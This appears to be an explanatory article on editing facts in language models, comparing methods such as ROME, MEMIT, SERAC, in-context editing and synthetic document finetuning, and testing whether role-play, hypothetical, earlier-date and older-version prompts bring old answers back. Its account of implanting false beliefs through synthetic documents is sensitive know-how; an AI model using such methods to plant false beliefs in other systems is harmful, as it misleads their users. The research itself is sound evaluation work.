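# Role-play, hypothetical and earlier-date prompts as tests of edited facts in language models

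## What does it mean to edit a fact, and what is a framing?

Knowledge editing, or model editing, is a group of techniques for changing single facts in a large language model without retraining it from scratch. A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Some of what it learns is wrong, and some goes out of date after the text was written, as when a government changes or a company appoints a new chief executive. Retraining costs too much to repeat for every such change, so researchers look for ways to replace one answer and leave the rest of the model as it was.

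The simplest way to check an edit is to ask the model the question again and see whether it gives the new answer. But users also ask models to play a character, suppose something, answer as of an earlier year, or answer as an older version of themselves, and the model sometimes gives the old answer to these prompts. The old answer may be correct, since a model asked about 2022 should name the president of 2022, but it may also mean that the edit did not fully work. Few experiments have tested models with edited weights on such prompts, and much of the evidence comes from unedited models or from models that researchers trained to forget something.

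### Facts as triples

Researchers who study model editing write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit as replacing the current object with a new one, or (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*). For the US presidency, the subject is the United States, the relation is "has as its president", the old answer o is Joe Biden, and from January 2025 the new answer o* is Donald Trump. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "The president of the US is" with Biden as the new answer, so Biden is o* in that edit and o in the later one.

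A triple has no slot for a date. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) rules out any list of edits that gives the same subject and relation two different objects, so one list can't make Michael Jordan both a baseball player and a footballer. A list with both Biden and Trump as president would break this rule, although each entry is true of its own years. When a triple does involve time, the wording tends to imply it. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the sample triple "The latest Olympic Game", "was held in", "Paris", which stops being true as soon as the next Games open.

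Triples also run in one direction, from subject to object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) includes an edit with Emmanuel Macron as the subject, which changes the country he is president of from France to England. Meng and colleagues note that the method in their GPT paper needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and the same sentence reversed. So changing how a model completes "The president of the United States is" may leave its completion of "Joe Biden is the president of" unchanged.

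### Four families of method

*Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) sorts editing methods by whether the new fact goes into the model's parameters (its numerical weights), an added memory module, or the prompt. Training on synthetic documents also changes parameters, but it differs enough from the more targeted methods to count as a fourth family.

Locate-then-edit methods change a few weight matrices that seem to hold the fact. To find them, Meng and colleagues ran a prompt normally, ran it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the model no longer gave the right answer, and then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones recovered it. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token (word piece)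 of the subject, recovered an average of 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came through the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix W in such a layer as a lookup table. A key vector k that encodes the subject goes in, and a value vector v that encodes the subject's properties comes out, so Wk ≈ v. ROME computes a key k* by averaging the subject's activations over a set of short random lead-ins, and finds by gradient descent a value v* that makes the model output o*. It then writes the pair into the matrix:

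Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C is a covariance matrix of keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying out gives Ŵk* = v*, as intended. For any other key k, the output is the old value Wk plus a multiple of the change that depends on how far k overlaps with k*. A framing can therefore change the edit's effect by altering the subject's key. These models process text from left to right, so only words before the subject can alter its key. "It is June 2022. The president of the United States is" shifts the key somewhat. In "The president of the United States in June 2022 was", the date comes after the subject, so it can affect only later steps of the computation.

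MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands of edits at once by spreading the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). In each layer it solves a least-squares problem that weighs the new associations against those already present. The solution is Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where K₁ holds the new keys, R is the gap between the new values and what the old weights return, and C₀ sets how much weight the old associations get. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still takes MEMIT as the representative method of the family. AlphaEdit adds a projection P chosen so that ΔPK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of knowledge that the edit should preserve. In practice K₀ comes from about 100,000 Wikipedia triples, so it explicitly protects "president in 2022" only if a sampled triple happens to contain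 it. None of these methods changes the attention layers or the feed-forward layers outside the chosen range. To the extent that the mathematics works, they also preserve what the model stores under other subjects, including Biden.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, left the model unchanged and added a wrapper called SERAC, which stores each edit as text in a cache. For every question, a small network called the scope classifier estimates the probability that one of the cached edits bears on it. If the probability is at least 0.5, another small network, the counterfactual model, answers from the question and the edit together. Otherwise the original model answers. The method therefore depends on judging the scope of an edit, meaning the set of questions whose answers it ought to change. For the edit "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", the scope includes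 "True or False: Theresa May is the UK PM". One edit in the paper's fact-checking data concerns the teams that an American football conference sent to the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. Its out-of-scope partner is almost the same claim but ends in 2017, so a change of one year is enough to send a question back to the unedited model. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) leaves methods of this type out of its experiments on detecting edits, because removing the added module also undoes the edit.

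In-context editing also leaves the weights unchanged, but states the new fact in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues' version, IKE, places up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each shows the model how to copy a new fact, apply it to a reworded question, or retain the old answer where the new fact is irrelevant. On GPT-J, IKE made the new answer more probable than the old one for 100% of edit prompts and 95.2% of paraphrases, compared with 100% and 99.6% for ROME. The old fact is still in the weights, and *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many low-value "retain" examples can make the model revert to it.

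Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) implants a fact by training the model on documents, as in pretraining. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) start from a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact holds, with background and consequences. From this, a language model lists document types, proposes ideas for documents, and writes full documents, which it then criticises and revises. The researchers finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They put a tag at the start of each synthetic document and excluded it from the training loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the implanted fact too readily when answering unrelated questions.

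Their facts were mostly false ones (cakes bake at 450°F, not 350°F) rather than updates. For the presidency, the documents could be news reports and encyclopedia entries, and they could mention that Biden held the office until January 2025, which a bare triple cannot. SDF has no step for finding or deleting the old fact, so what the model learned about Biden's term in pretraining remains except where the new documents outweigh it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a cross between SDF and in-context editing, which finetunes the model on 200 to 500 documents per fact, with each document's fact stated in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation).

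### The usual scores

Researchers mostly evaluate edits with three scores. The names vary, but what the scores measure has hardly changed. The ROME paper uses efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses reliability, generality and specificity. Reliability is success on the edit prompt, here "The president of the United States is". Generality is success on equivalent questions, such as "Who is the US president?", and on questions whose answers depend on the fact. Specificity is the absence of change elsewhere, so the model should complete "The president of Russia is" as it did before the edit.

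CounterFact, the benchmark that accompanied ROME, contains 21,919 false facts for testing edits. An edit succeeds on a prompt if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, P(o*) > P(o). On prompts about nearby subjects for which the old object is true, the old object must have the higher probability. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on edit prompts, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on nearby subjects. Because the measure only compares the two probabilities, an edit can pass even if the old answer is almost as probable as the new one.

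The prompts used for the three scores don't vary the speaker, the time or the supposition. A paraphrase rewords the question but keeps its standpoint, and a specificity prompt asks about another subject. "Who was the US president in June 2022?" has the same subject and relation as the edit but a different correct answer, so it is neither a paraphrase nor a specificity prompt. Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) object more generally in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* that existing benchmarks mostly make minor changes of wording.

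### Four framings

A framing is wording added to a question that changes who is speaking, when, or under what supposition, but not the fact being asked about. A bare prompt is the question without a framing.

| Framing | Sample question | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| In character | "You are Joe Biden's press secretary. Who is the president of the United States?" | Give the answer the character would give |
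| Hypothetical | "Suppose the president of 2024 were still in office. Who would be president of the United States today?" | Accept the premise and work out what follows |
| Earlier date | "It is June 2022. Who is the president of the United States?" | Move the present back and answer from there |
| Older model version | "Answer as you would have before your last update. Who is the president of the United States?" | Predict the output of an earlier model |

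To speak in character, a model must guess what the character knows, and its answer may contradict the one it gives to the bare prompt. Many characters also imply a date. Biden's press secretary held the job before January 2025, so the sample question partly implies a date. A schoolteacher in Ohio doesn't imply one, so the answer for her should still be Trump.

A hypothetical depends on the old fact, so a model that had lost all trace of who was president in 2024 could not answer the sample question. The premise has to be chosen carefully, because "Suppose the 2024 election had gone the other way" leads to Kamala Harris, who was neither the old answer nor the new one.

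A prompt can tell the model that an earlier date is the present, as in "It is June 2022", or ask about that date as the past, as in "Who was president in June 2022?" Researchers also use a stricter instruction, called a prompted knowledge cutoff, which tells the model to answer as if it knew nothing about events after a given date.

The meaning of the older-version framing depends on the editing method. Under SERAC or in-context editing, the earlier model still exists, and anyone can run it by removing the cache or the prompt. After a change to the weights, the model has no access to an earlier copy and can only infer what it would have answered. Slocum and colleagues tried a related instruction that begins "You were just finetuned on something false" and then asks for what the model actually believes. Unlike a request for the older version's answer, this instruction labels the edit as false.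 Under any of these framings, whether an old answer is correct depends on both the wording of the prompt and the purpose of the edit.

### Retrieval and reconstruction

A model can give an old answer by retrieval, when the link from the United States to Biden survives in the weights, or in the unedited model behind a wrapper, and the framing steers the computation towards it. The model can also rebuild the answer from connected facts that nobody edited, such as that Biden won the 2020 election and that Harris was his vice-president. Or it can take the answer from the prompt. The press-secretary question above contains Biden's name, so a model with no memory of his presidency might still copy it.

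The two are hard to tell apart from outputs alone, as experiments by Ma and colleagues show. They edited 50 false facts into Llama-2-7B-chat with MEMIT and had GPT-4 play a user who approached each fact through related topics, without giving away the new answer. In 38% of the dialogues, the edited model went back to the original answer, typically after giving the new one. One edit made Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*. When asked about his profession, the model correctly said he is a biologist, then contradicted its earlier answer about the book. Ma and colleagues conclude that the original memory can still be traced through neighbouring facts. That is plausible, but a biologist is an unlikely author for a horror novel, so the model could have changed its answer partly by inference.

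Ma and colleagues put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before the question, with the old answer removed. For MEMIT, their measure of reversion to the old answer was 14.5 with the passage, compared with 2.0 for a plain paraphrase without one. The model could not have copied the old answer from the passage, but it may have inferred it from the remaining clues. When the user instead cast doubt on the new fact, in one version suggesting the original answer outright, accuracy on the new fact fell from 99.9% on the direct prompt to 24.2%. A model that gives the old answer after such a suggestion may only be agreeing with the user. To isolate retrieval, an experimenter would have to keep the old answer out of the prompt and choose a fact with few connected clues. The presidency is a poor choice because almost anything a model knows about American politics in 2022 points to Biden.

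## When is the old answer correct, and when is it leakage?

Whether an old answer is correct or leakage depends on the reason for the edit. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish knowledge correction, which repairs something the model learned wrongly, from knowledge updating, which follows a change in the world. They object that earlier editing methods ignored this difference and overwrote the old answer. They argue that after an update, the model should keep the old answer as history, so it can still name the former president or the president in 2005.

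### Four purposes

Yin and colleagues add two dates to the triple, making it (s, r, o, tₛ, tᵤ), where the fact holds from tₛ until tᵤ. An update might replace (United States, president, Trump, 2017, 2021) with (United States, president, Biden, 2021, –), and each entry stays true for its own years. A correction doesn't fit this notation, because the old answer was never true and so has no dates. Yin and colleagues therefore limit their task to outdated facts.

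A weakness of their definition of updating is that it covers "evolving cognitive paradigms" as well as changes in the world. Many physicians in 1850 blamed cholera on bad air, a theory medicine later abandoned. But bad air didn't cause cholera in 1850 either, so an edit from "bad air" to "a bacterium" is a correction. Asking whether the old answer was true at the time is safer than asking whether people believed it. The number of planets is harder to classify. Astronomers changed the definition of a planet in 2006, and "nine" was right under the earlier one, so an edit to "eight" is better treated as an update.

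Counterfactual edits install a false fact, usually for an experiment, and benchmarks rely heavily on them. *AKEW* (2024) describes benchmark edits as mainly outdated updates or fabricated facts, such as the claim that Iveco, a truck maker, produced the iPhone 5. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, observe that almost all evaluations change true answers to false ones.

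A deletion removes an answer without replacing it. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, gives private personal information as an example of what might be deleted. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, test erasure separately from modification and insertion. Insertion adds a fact where the model had no answer before, so there is no old answer to leak.

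Many editing methods cannot represent the purpose of an edit. For the same prompt and new answer, ROME computes the same change to the weights whether the editor is correcting an error or recording an event. Most editing algorithms receive only an input such as "The Space Needle is in" and an output such as "London", with no source or evidence, which Hase and colleagues call the problem of missing context. A model might still infer which kind of edit it is from other facts it has learned, such as Biden taking office in 2021. Synthetic documents can explicitly identify the edit as a correction or an update.

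Real collections of edits also mix updates with corrections. *Carpe Diem* (2023) sorts changes to Wikipedia into recent news, additions or corrections to existing information, and grammatical fixes. Anyone who draws edits from the differences between two versions of Wikipedia therefore needs to label which are updates and which are corrections before scoring questions about the past.

### The correct answer for each purpose and framing

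The table uses one example for each purpose. The update replaces Biden with Trump as president, and the correction replaces Sydney with Canberra as Australia's capital. The counterfactual edit makes Richard Dawkins the author of *Misery*, a novel by Stephen King. The deletion removes a private person's home address.

| Framing | Update (Biden → Trump) | Correction (Sydney → Canberra) | Counterfactual edit (King → Dawkins) | Deletion (address → no answer) |
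|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | New: it holds today | New: the old answer was an error | New: the edit aimed to install it | None: the edit aimed to remove it |
| Earlier date | Old: it held then | New: Canberra was the capital in 1990 too | New: a book's author doesn't change with time | None: the address is private whatever the date |
| In character | Old for a character who lives before the change, new for one who lives after it | New, unless the character would believe the error | New: the character lives in a world where the edit holds | None: a role gives no right to the address |
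| Hypothetical | Whatever follows from the premise: old if it keeps Biden in office | Whatever follows from the premise: old only if it makes Sydney the capital | Whatever follows from the premise: new if it leaves the authorship alone | None: a premise doesn't cancel the deletion |
| Older model version | Old, if the earlier model gave it: the question is about the model | Old, as a report of the earlier error | Old, as a report of the earlier answer | None: an accurate report would disclose the address |

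*PRISM Edit* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for dates when a fact is updated. The edited model must give the old answer for a date before the change, and the new answer for a date after it or when the prompt has no date.

A question that gives only a year can have two correct answers, as "Who was president in 2025?" does. Huang and colleagues date each fact in their benchmark to the day because people can change roles mid-year. When an edit corrects an error, the right answer for an earlier date may be neither the old answer nor the new one. For example, Australia's capital was Canberra in 1990, but its parliament sat in Melbourne in 1920.

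Counterfactual edits are harder to date. Hase and colleagues point out that denying a true fact often leaves many possible worlds open: if the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, nobody could say where the prime minister lived instead. Similarly, an edit that moves a footballer to a club he never joined doesn't settle where he played five years earlier. The experimenter can choose relations that don't change with time, such as authorship, or can specify the history. Huang and colleagues specify the history in one version of their benchmark, which keeps the real earlier office-holder and replaces only the successor with a false one. The old answer then applies to a definite period, and the model can't have learned the new answer in pretraining.

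Some relations also have several correct answers. *SetKE* (2025) argues that the usual formulation of editing, which replaces one object with another, doesn't work for such relations. Hase and colleagues found an example in CounterFact, which treats "actor" as the only answer to a prompt about Tom Hanks's profession, although a web search lists 13 professions. If an edit adds "producer", a model that later answers "actor" hasn't leaked anything.

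### Hard cases

Suppose an editor has corrected a model that used to give Sydney as the capital of Australia. If a user asks about 1990, the answer "Sydney" is leakage, because Canberra was already the capital then. If the user asks what the model would have said before its last update, "Sydney" may be accurate, but the experimenter has to run a saved copy of the original model to check. Even an accurate answer may be a guess that the model once made a common mistake. When an edit corrects an error, asking about the model's earlier answer is therefore a better test of self-prediction than of leakage.

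When an edit is meant to delete a fact, the old answer is leakage even if it is accurate. A model that reports the address it used to give has disclosed that address, and Ma and colleagues list this kind of reversion as a risk to confidentiality.

A model playing a physician in 1850 should blame cholera on bad air, even after an edit has corrected its own answer to "a bacterium". The question "What caused cholera in 1850?" should still get the answer "a bacterium", because it is about the actual cause rather than the physician's beliefs. "It is 1850. What causes cholera?" is ambiguous, since a model could reasonably read it as an instruction to use only the knowledge of that year. Edits that update a fact that has changed over time tend to hide this problem, because the old answer was both believed and true at the earlier date. For example, Biden's press secretary in 2022 correctly believed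 that Biden was president.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) classifies statements by whether they are true today and whether a historical figure would have accepted them. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false, but Charles Darwin would probably have endorsed it. The paper compares such statements with other false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. The same comparison would help with edited facts. When a model playing someone from 1850 gives the old answer, the role explains it if the belief was common at the time. If nobody believed it then, a faulty edit is the more likely explanation.

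If a model still names King as the author of *Misery* after the counterfactual edit, it is right about the world, but the edit has failed, because the experimenter was testing whether the new answer would hold. It is less clear how far such a result applies to edits that correct a model's errors. Much of what a model knows about King supports the old answer, but when an edit corrects Australia's capital to Canberra, much of what the model knows about Australian government supports the new one.

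Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, estimated how deeply the original facts are embedded by counting the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object. At least 1,000 articles mention both for 10.16% of the edits in CounterFact and 38.43% of those in MQuAKE-CF, another benchmark of false facts. After finetuning on counterfactual edits to such pairs, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. This suggests that results from counterfactual edits understate how well an ordinary correction would work.

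Hase and colleagues cite a contrary earlier finding that injecting falsehoods is easier than correcting a model's mistaken beliefs. Common errors may have plenty of support in the training text, as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital presumably does. Until someone measures leakage after both kinds of edit on the same model, the rates from counterfactual edits are a poor guide to leakage after corrections.

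### A definition of leakage

An answer counts as leakage when all of these conditions hold:

- The model asserts the old answer, and doesn't just mention it in order to reject it.
- The purpose of the edit doesn't leave the old answer correct for the time or world that the question is about.
- The framing doesn't make the old answer correct either, whether as a character's belief, as a consequence of a premise, or as a report about an earlier model.

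Scoring depends on whether the old answer must be asserted or only has to appear. Ma and colleagues count a reversion whenever the original answer appears in the output, so "Canberra, not Sydney" would count as one.

A character whose role permits mistakes is a useful test of the definition. If the corrected model plays a tourist who assumes that every country's largest city is its capital, it may name Sydney as Australia's capital. The correction doesn't make this old answer right, but the framing does, because the tourist's belief implies it, so the answer isn't leakage. The same answer would be leakage if the model were playing a present-day geography teacher, who has no such belief.

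A tourist who is merely careless about geography is an intermediate case. He could answer Sydney, but also Melbourne or Auckland, so a single answer of Sydney doesn't show whether the old error has leaked. It is more useful to check whether the edited model names Sydney more often than a model that never held the error.

Hase and colleagues point out that if a language model has no beliefs of its own and instead simulates the many authors whose text it learned from, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. The teacher might be a simulated speaker whose beliefs the edit didn't change. That would explain her answer but wouldn't make it correct, because the definition classifies answers regardless of their cause. Finding the cause would take further experiments.

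The definition also doesn't cover the reverse mistake, in which a character who lives in 2022 names Trump as president. *TimeChara* (2024) calls this point-in-time character hallucination, and gives Julius Caesar discussing his favourite film as an example of a character who knows too much. An evaluation that counted only leakage would give a perfect score to a model that could no longer recall any past facts. Yin and colleagues found something close to this after ordinary edits. Historical recall therefore needs a separate score.

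### Controls

To show that a framing brings back the old answer, an experimenter must compare rates across many questions and rule out other explanations. The most basic control is to try the same framing on the unedited model. If that model doesn't give the old answer either, the edit had nothing to suppress. When Ma and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-2-7B-chat on CounterFact prompts, it gave the original answer only 31.8% of the time, or 57.0% with an instruction and worked examples.

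The wording has to be identical for both models. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, studied whether characters reveal things they could not have heard, and found that small format changes had very large effects. For Gemma-4-31B, changing only the layout of the scene description raised the measured leak from 0 to 62 percentage points.

A framing also lengthens the prompt, and extra text might weaken an edit regardless of its content. A neutral preamble of the same length tests for this. Sturgeon and colleagues, who evoked a persona by listing biographical facts, used such a control by substituting neutral facts of the same length. In another version, they substituted facts about other personas. Ma and colleagues came close with their "noisy" prompts, which begin with a passage about an unrelated subject, but a passage about the edited subject follows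 it, so the result doesn't separate the effect of length from that of content.

For framings that use dates, the experimenter should also try a date after the change. "It is June 2026" has the same form and length as "It is June 2022", but calls for the new answer. If the model answers "Biden" with both, it is reacting to the presence of a date, not to the date itself.

As in any test of retrieval, no prompt should contain the old answer.

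The last control is a bare question after the framing has ended. The prompt should close the framing explicitly, for example with "That is the end of the role-play", because otherwise the model could reasonably answer as if it were still June 2022. The prompt also shouldn't express disagreement. Sturgeon and colleagues follow an in-character claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", which suits their test of how firmly a model maintains the claim but pushes the model towards a different answer.

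The experimenter should ask this question both in the same conversation and in a new one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed role-play conversations to Gemma 3 and tracked an internal direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. For questions on the topic of the conversation, the two kinds of answer switched positions along this direction, while answers to general science questions mostly kept theirs. In Zhang's experiments, after four neutral exchanges, characters were still using information they should not have had. An old answer in the same conversation may therefore be a carry-over from the role-play, whereas an old answer in a new conversation suggests a problem with the edit.

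Zhang's study also controls for guessing. Each of its 480 scenes has a twin that differs only in a hidden fact, such as which object is in which place. A reply scores 1 if it names the fact from its own scene and minus 1 if it names the fact from the twin. A character who guesses "the basement" in both versions gains a point in one and loses a point in the other, so the guesses cancel out. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used speech they couldn't understand at 67 points above this baseline, and speech they couldn't hear at 72. The hidden facts were in the prompt rather than the weights, so these figures don't measure recall of edited facts, but the same design would work for them. An experimenter could train one copy of a model to believe that the capital is Sydney and another that it is Melbourne, correct both to Canberra, and ask each to play the careless tourist. If the first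 copy names Sydney more often than the second does, the difference comes from the old error rather than the role.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter applies 200 updates and 200 corrections to a model and asks one question about each fact in every condition. No prompt contains the old answer. All the numbers here are invented.

| Condition | Old answers, updates | Old answers, corrections |
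|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, earlier date | 90% | 80% |
| Edited model, bare prompt | 4% | 4% |
| Edited model, neutral preamble | 7% | 6% |
| Edited model, date after the change | 10% | 9% |
| Edited model, earlier date | 60% | 30% |
| Edited model, bare follow-up in the same conversation | 15% | 14% |

The effect of the earlier date is the rate under that date minus the rate under the later one:

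Updates: 60 − 10 = 50 points

Corrections: 30 − 9 = 21 points

The later-date result is the only baseline to subtract here, because it already includes the effect of a longer prompt. That effect is 3 points for updates and 2 for corrections, as measured with the neutral preamble, and subtracting the preamble result as well would count it twice.

For corrections, the model gave the old answer 30% of the time, and all of this is leakage because none of the old answers was ever true. The earlier date accounts for 21 points, and the other 9 would have appeared under the later date too. For updates, the 50-point increase under the earlier date may combine historical recall with the same tendency to return to the old answer whether or not it was ever true. If that tendency is equally strong in both sets, the part that depends on the old answer having been true is 50 − 21 = 29 points. With 200 facts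 in each set, and treating the four rates as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 11 points either way.

The assumption of equal strength is doubtful unless the two sets contain similar facts. Ma and colleagues found that edits to popular facts hold up less well when the question is reworded, so a set of famous presidents and a set of obscure capitals would not be comparable. A stricter design would use the same fact for both purposes. The experimenter could teach a model that an invented person runs an invented company, then finetune one copy on documents saying she stepped down in 2025 and another on documents saying she never held the job. The first copy should name her when asked who ran the company in 2023, and the second should not.

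When prompted with an earlier date, the unedited model gave the old answer for 90% of updates and the edited model for 60%. The old answer is correct in these cases, so editing reduced historical recall by 30 points. For corrections, the old answer is an error even under an earlier date. Editing reduced that error by 50 points, from 80% to 30%, but did not eliminate it.

For updates, the old answer is 11 points more common in the follow-up question than under the bare prompt (15 − 4). For corrections, it is 10 points more common (14 − 4). Both increases are leakage, since the framing is over and the follow-up question is about the present. A test that stopped at the earlier-date prompt would miss the leakage for updates, because the old answer is correct under that prompt.

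## How well can an unedited model answer as of an earlier date or as an older version?

If an unedited model names Trump when told that it is 2022, the same answer from an edited model is no evidence that the edit destroyed the old fact. Most measurements of unedited models come from work on forecasting. Researchers who test a model's forecasts on past events need answers that don't draw on how those events turned out, so they try prompting the model to answer as if its knowledge ended before the events.

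### Prompted cutoffs

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote two instructions that set an artificial cutoff. In one, they told the model that its memory ends on 31 December of the year before the cutoff year, that it must assume it never learned anything later, and that it should reply with only the answer. The other sets the same limit but allows silent step-by-step thinking. They tried both on DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o, using three sets of questions.

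The Factual subset has 675 yes-or-no questions whose answers changed because of an identifiable event since 1960, such as whether TikTok is accessible in India. These questions resemble updates. The paper's example is the US presidency, where the right answer for 2022 is Biden. The Semantic subset asks for definitions of 303 words that are new or have changed meaning. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, a model should define "TikTok" as the sound of a clock.

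The 689 questions in the Counterfactual subset ask about things that a later event changed, without mentioning the event. One asks in which year the Tokyo Olympics take place, with a cutoff of 2018. The organisers had planned the Games for 2020, and the pandemic moved them to 2021. A model with no information from after 2018 would answer 2020. A model that has learned "2021" must infer, without a cue in the question, that this date depends on an event after the cutoff. The presidency question is easier in this respect because it asks directly about the thing that changed.

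For the Factual and Counterfactual subsets, Gao and colleagues count a success when the cutoff instruction makes the model change its answer. For the Semantic subset, they convert definitions into sentence embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) and measure how close the model's output is to the old meaning relative to the new one:

share = cos(output, old) / [cos(output, old) + cos(output, new)]

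The model succeeds if the instruction raises this share by any amount. A definition whose share rises from 0.30 to 0.35 passes, although it still mostly describes the video app. An instruction that changed the wording at random would presumably raise the share about half the time.

Across the three models and two prompts, the average success rate was about 82.5% on the Factual subset, 70.0% on the Semantic subset and 19.2% on the Counterfactual subset. If a model could pass roughly half of the Semantic items by chance, 70.0% is a modest result. The Factual average is the most useful baseline for edited facts. It implies that an unedited model fails about one question in six even on questions directly about the change, so if an edited model succeeded 80% of the time, the edit might have lowered its success rate very little.

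Reasoning models, which generate a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, did much better on the Counterfactual subset. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.72 and 0.70 with the two prompts, and OpenAI's o3 scored 0.48 and 0.53, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored no higher than 0.20. On the Factual subset, the two kinds of model had much closer scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that Counterfactual questions require causal reasoning, whereas Factual ones only require recalling what was true at the time.

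Some of the questions don't need causal reasoning, though. One question, with a cutoff of 2005, is when the YouTube Partner Program launched, and the options are 2006, 2007, 2009 and "Never launched". Every year offered falls after the cutoff, so a model can find the expected answer by elimination. A model whose training data really ended in 2004 would have no information about YouTube. Part of the reasoning models' advantage may therefore come from comparing dates rather than inferring what someone in 2004 would have expected.

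### Recalling the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept the first of these instructions and had the model write a sentence or two before its answer. In Self-Recall, the model restates its cutoff. In Question-Recall, it briefly summarizes relevant facts with their years. They tested each method alone and both together on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b.

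They also dropped every Factual and Counterfactual question that any of the three models got wrong without a cutoff, so that a failure couldn't come from not knowing the fact. For the Counterfactual subset, they report a Soft score, which accepts any answer except the one that is right without a cutoff, and a Hard score, which accepts only the answer that is right under the cutoff. For example, Equatorial Guinea hosted the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, but the expected answer with a 2010 cutoff is Morocco. A model that answers Nigeria passes on the Soft score and fails on the Hard score.

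The Hard scores on the Counterfactual subset were:

| Prompt | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 0.390 | 0.505 | 0.616 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.326 | 0.251 | 0.612 |
| With a plan, then a solution | 0.364 | 0.317 | 0.564 |
| With Self-Recall | 0.532 | 0.646 | 0.684 |
| With Question-Recall | 0.436 | 0.551 | 0.689 |
| With Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 0.586 | 0.664 | 0.702 |

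Step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. Asai and colleagues suggest that when a model reasons at length, it brings up facts from after the cutoff and bases its answer on them. Their sample outputs for the YouTube question fit this explanation. Asked to think step by step, the model gave 2007 as the year the programme began and chose that answer. After restating its cutoff, it chose "Never launched". But on the Factual subset, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 0.647 to 0.710, so the harm seems to depend on the kind of question.

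A model can answer correctly even when later knowledge enters its reasoning. One model, given a cutoff of 2021 and asked whether El Salvador uses Bitcoin as legal tender, wrote in its step-by-step reasoning that the country's legislature had passed the law on 9 June 2021. It then wrote that it had no information about events after 2020 and answered "No", which counts as a success. A model can also restate the cutoff and still answer with later knowledge. One wrote that its knowledge ended before 2003, then gave the modern definition of "flash mob", a term that was new in 2003.

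To see whether the distance of the cutoff matters, Asai and colleagues built a benchmark of 900 historical events, 100 from each century since the thirteenth. They kept only events that the model could date correctly. For each event, they asked whether an event of that name ever occurred, using ten cutoffs from the year of the event to nine years before it. With the cutoff instruction alone, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.720. It did worst when the cutoff was the year of the event (0.673) and best when the cutoff was nine years earlier (0.749). Self-Recall followed by Question-Recall raised the average to 0.895, with little variation between cutoffs. Step-by-step reasoning also helped (0.822 on average).

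However, the correct answer is "No" at all ten cutoffs, so some of the improvement could come from a greater tendency to answer "No". Adding cutoffs a few years after each event, where the correct answer is "Yes", would settle this.

### Does reasoning help?

The two papers' scores are not directly comparable, though their findings about reasoning seem to conflict. With the same instruction, GPT-4o scored 0.144 on the Counterfactual subset in Gao and colleagues' experiments and 0.567 in Asai and colleagues', even though the second figure is the Soft score, the closer match to the original measure. On the Factual subset, GPT-4o scored higher in Gao and colleagues' experiments (0.855) than in Asai and colleagues' (0.647).

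Differences in method could contribute to the difference in scores. Gao and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three checking models knew the answer, so the model under test might not have known it and had nothing to suppress. They also describe the Counterfactual questions as having two options, while Asai and colleagues describe four. These differences don't explain why one score rose while the other fell, so comparing prompts or models within each paper is safer than comparing results across papers.

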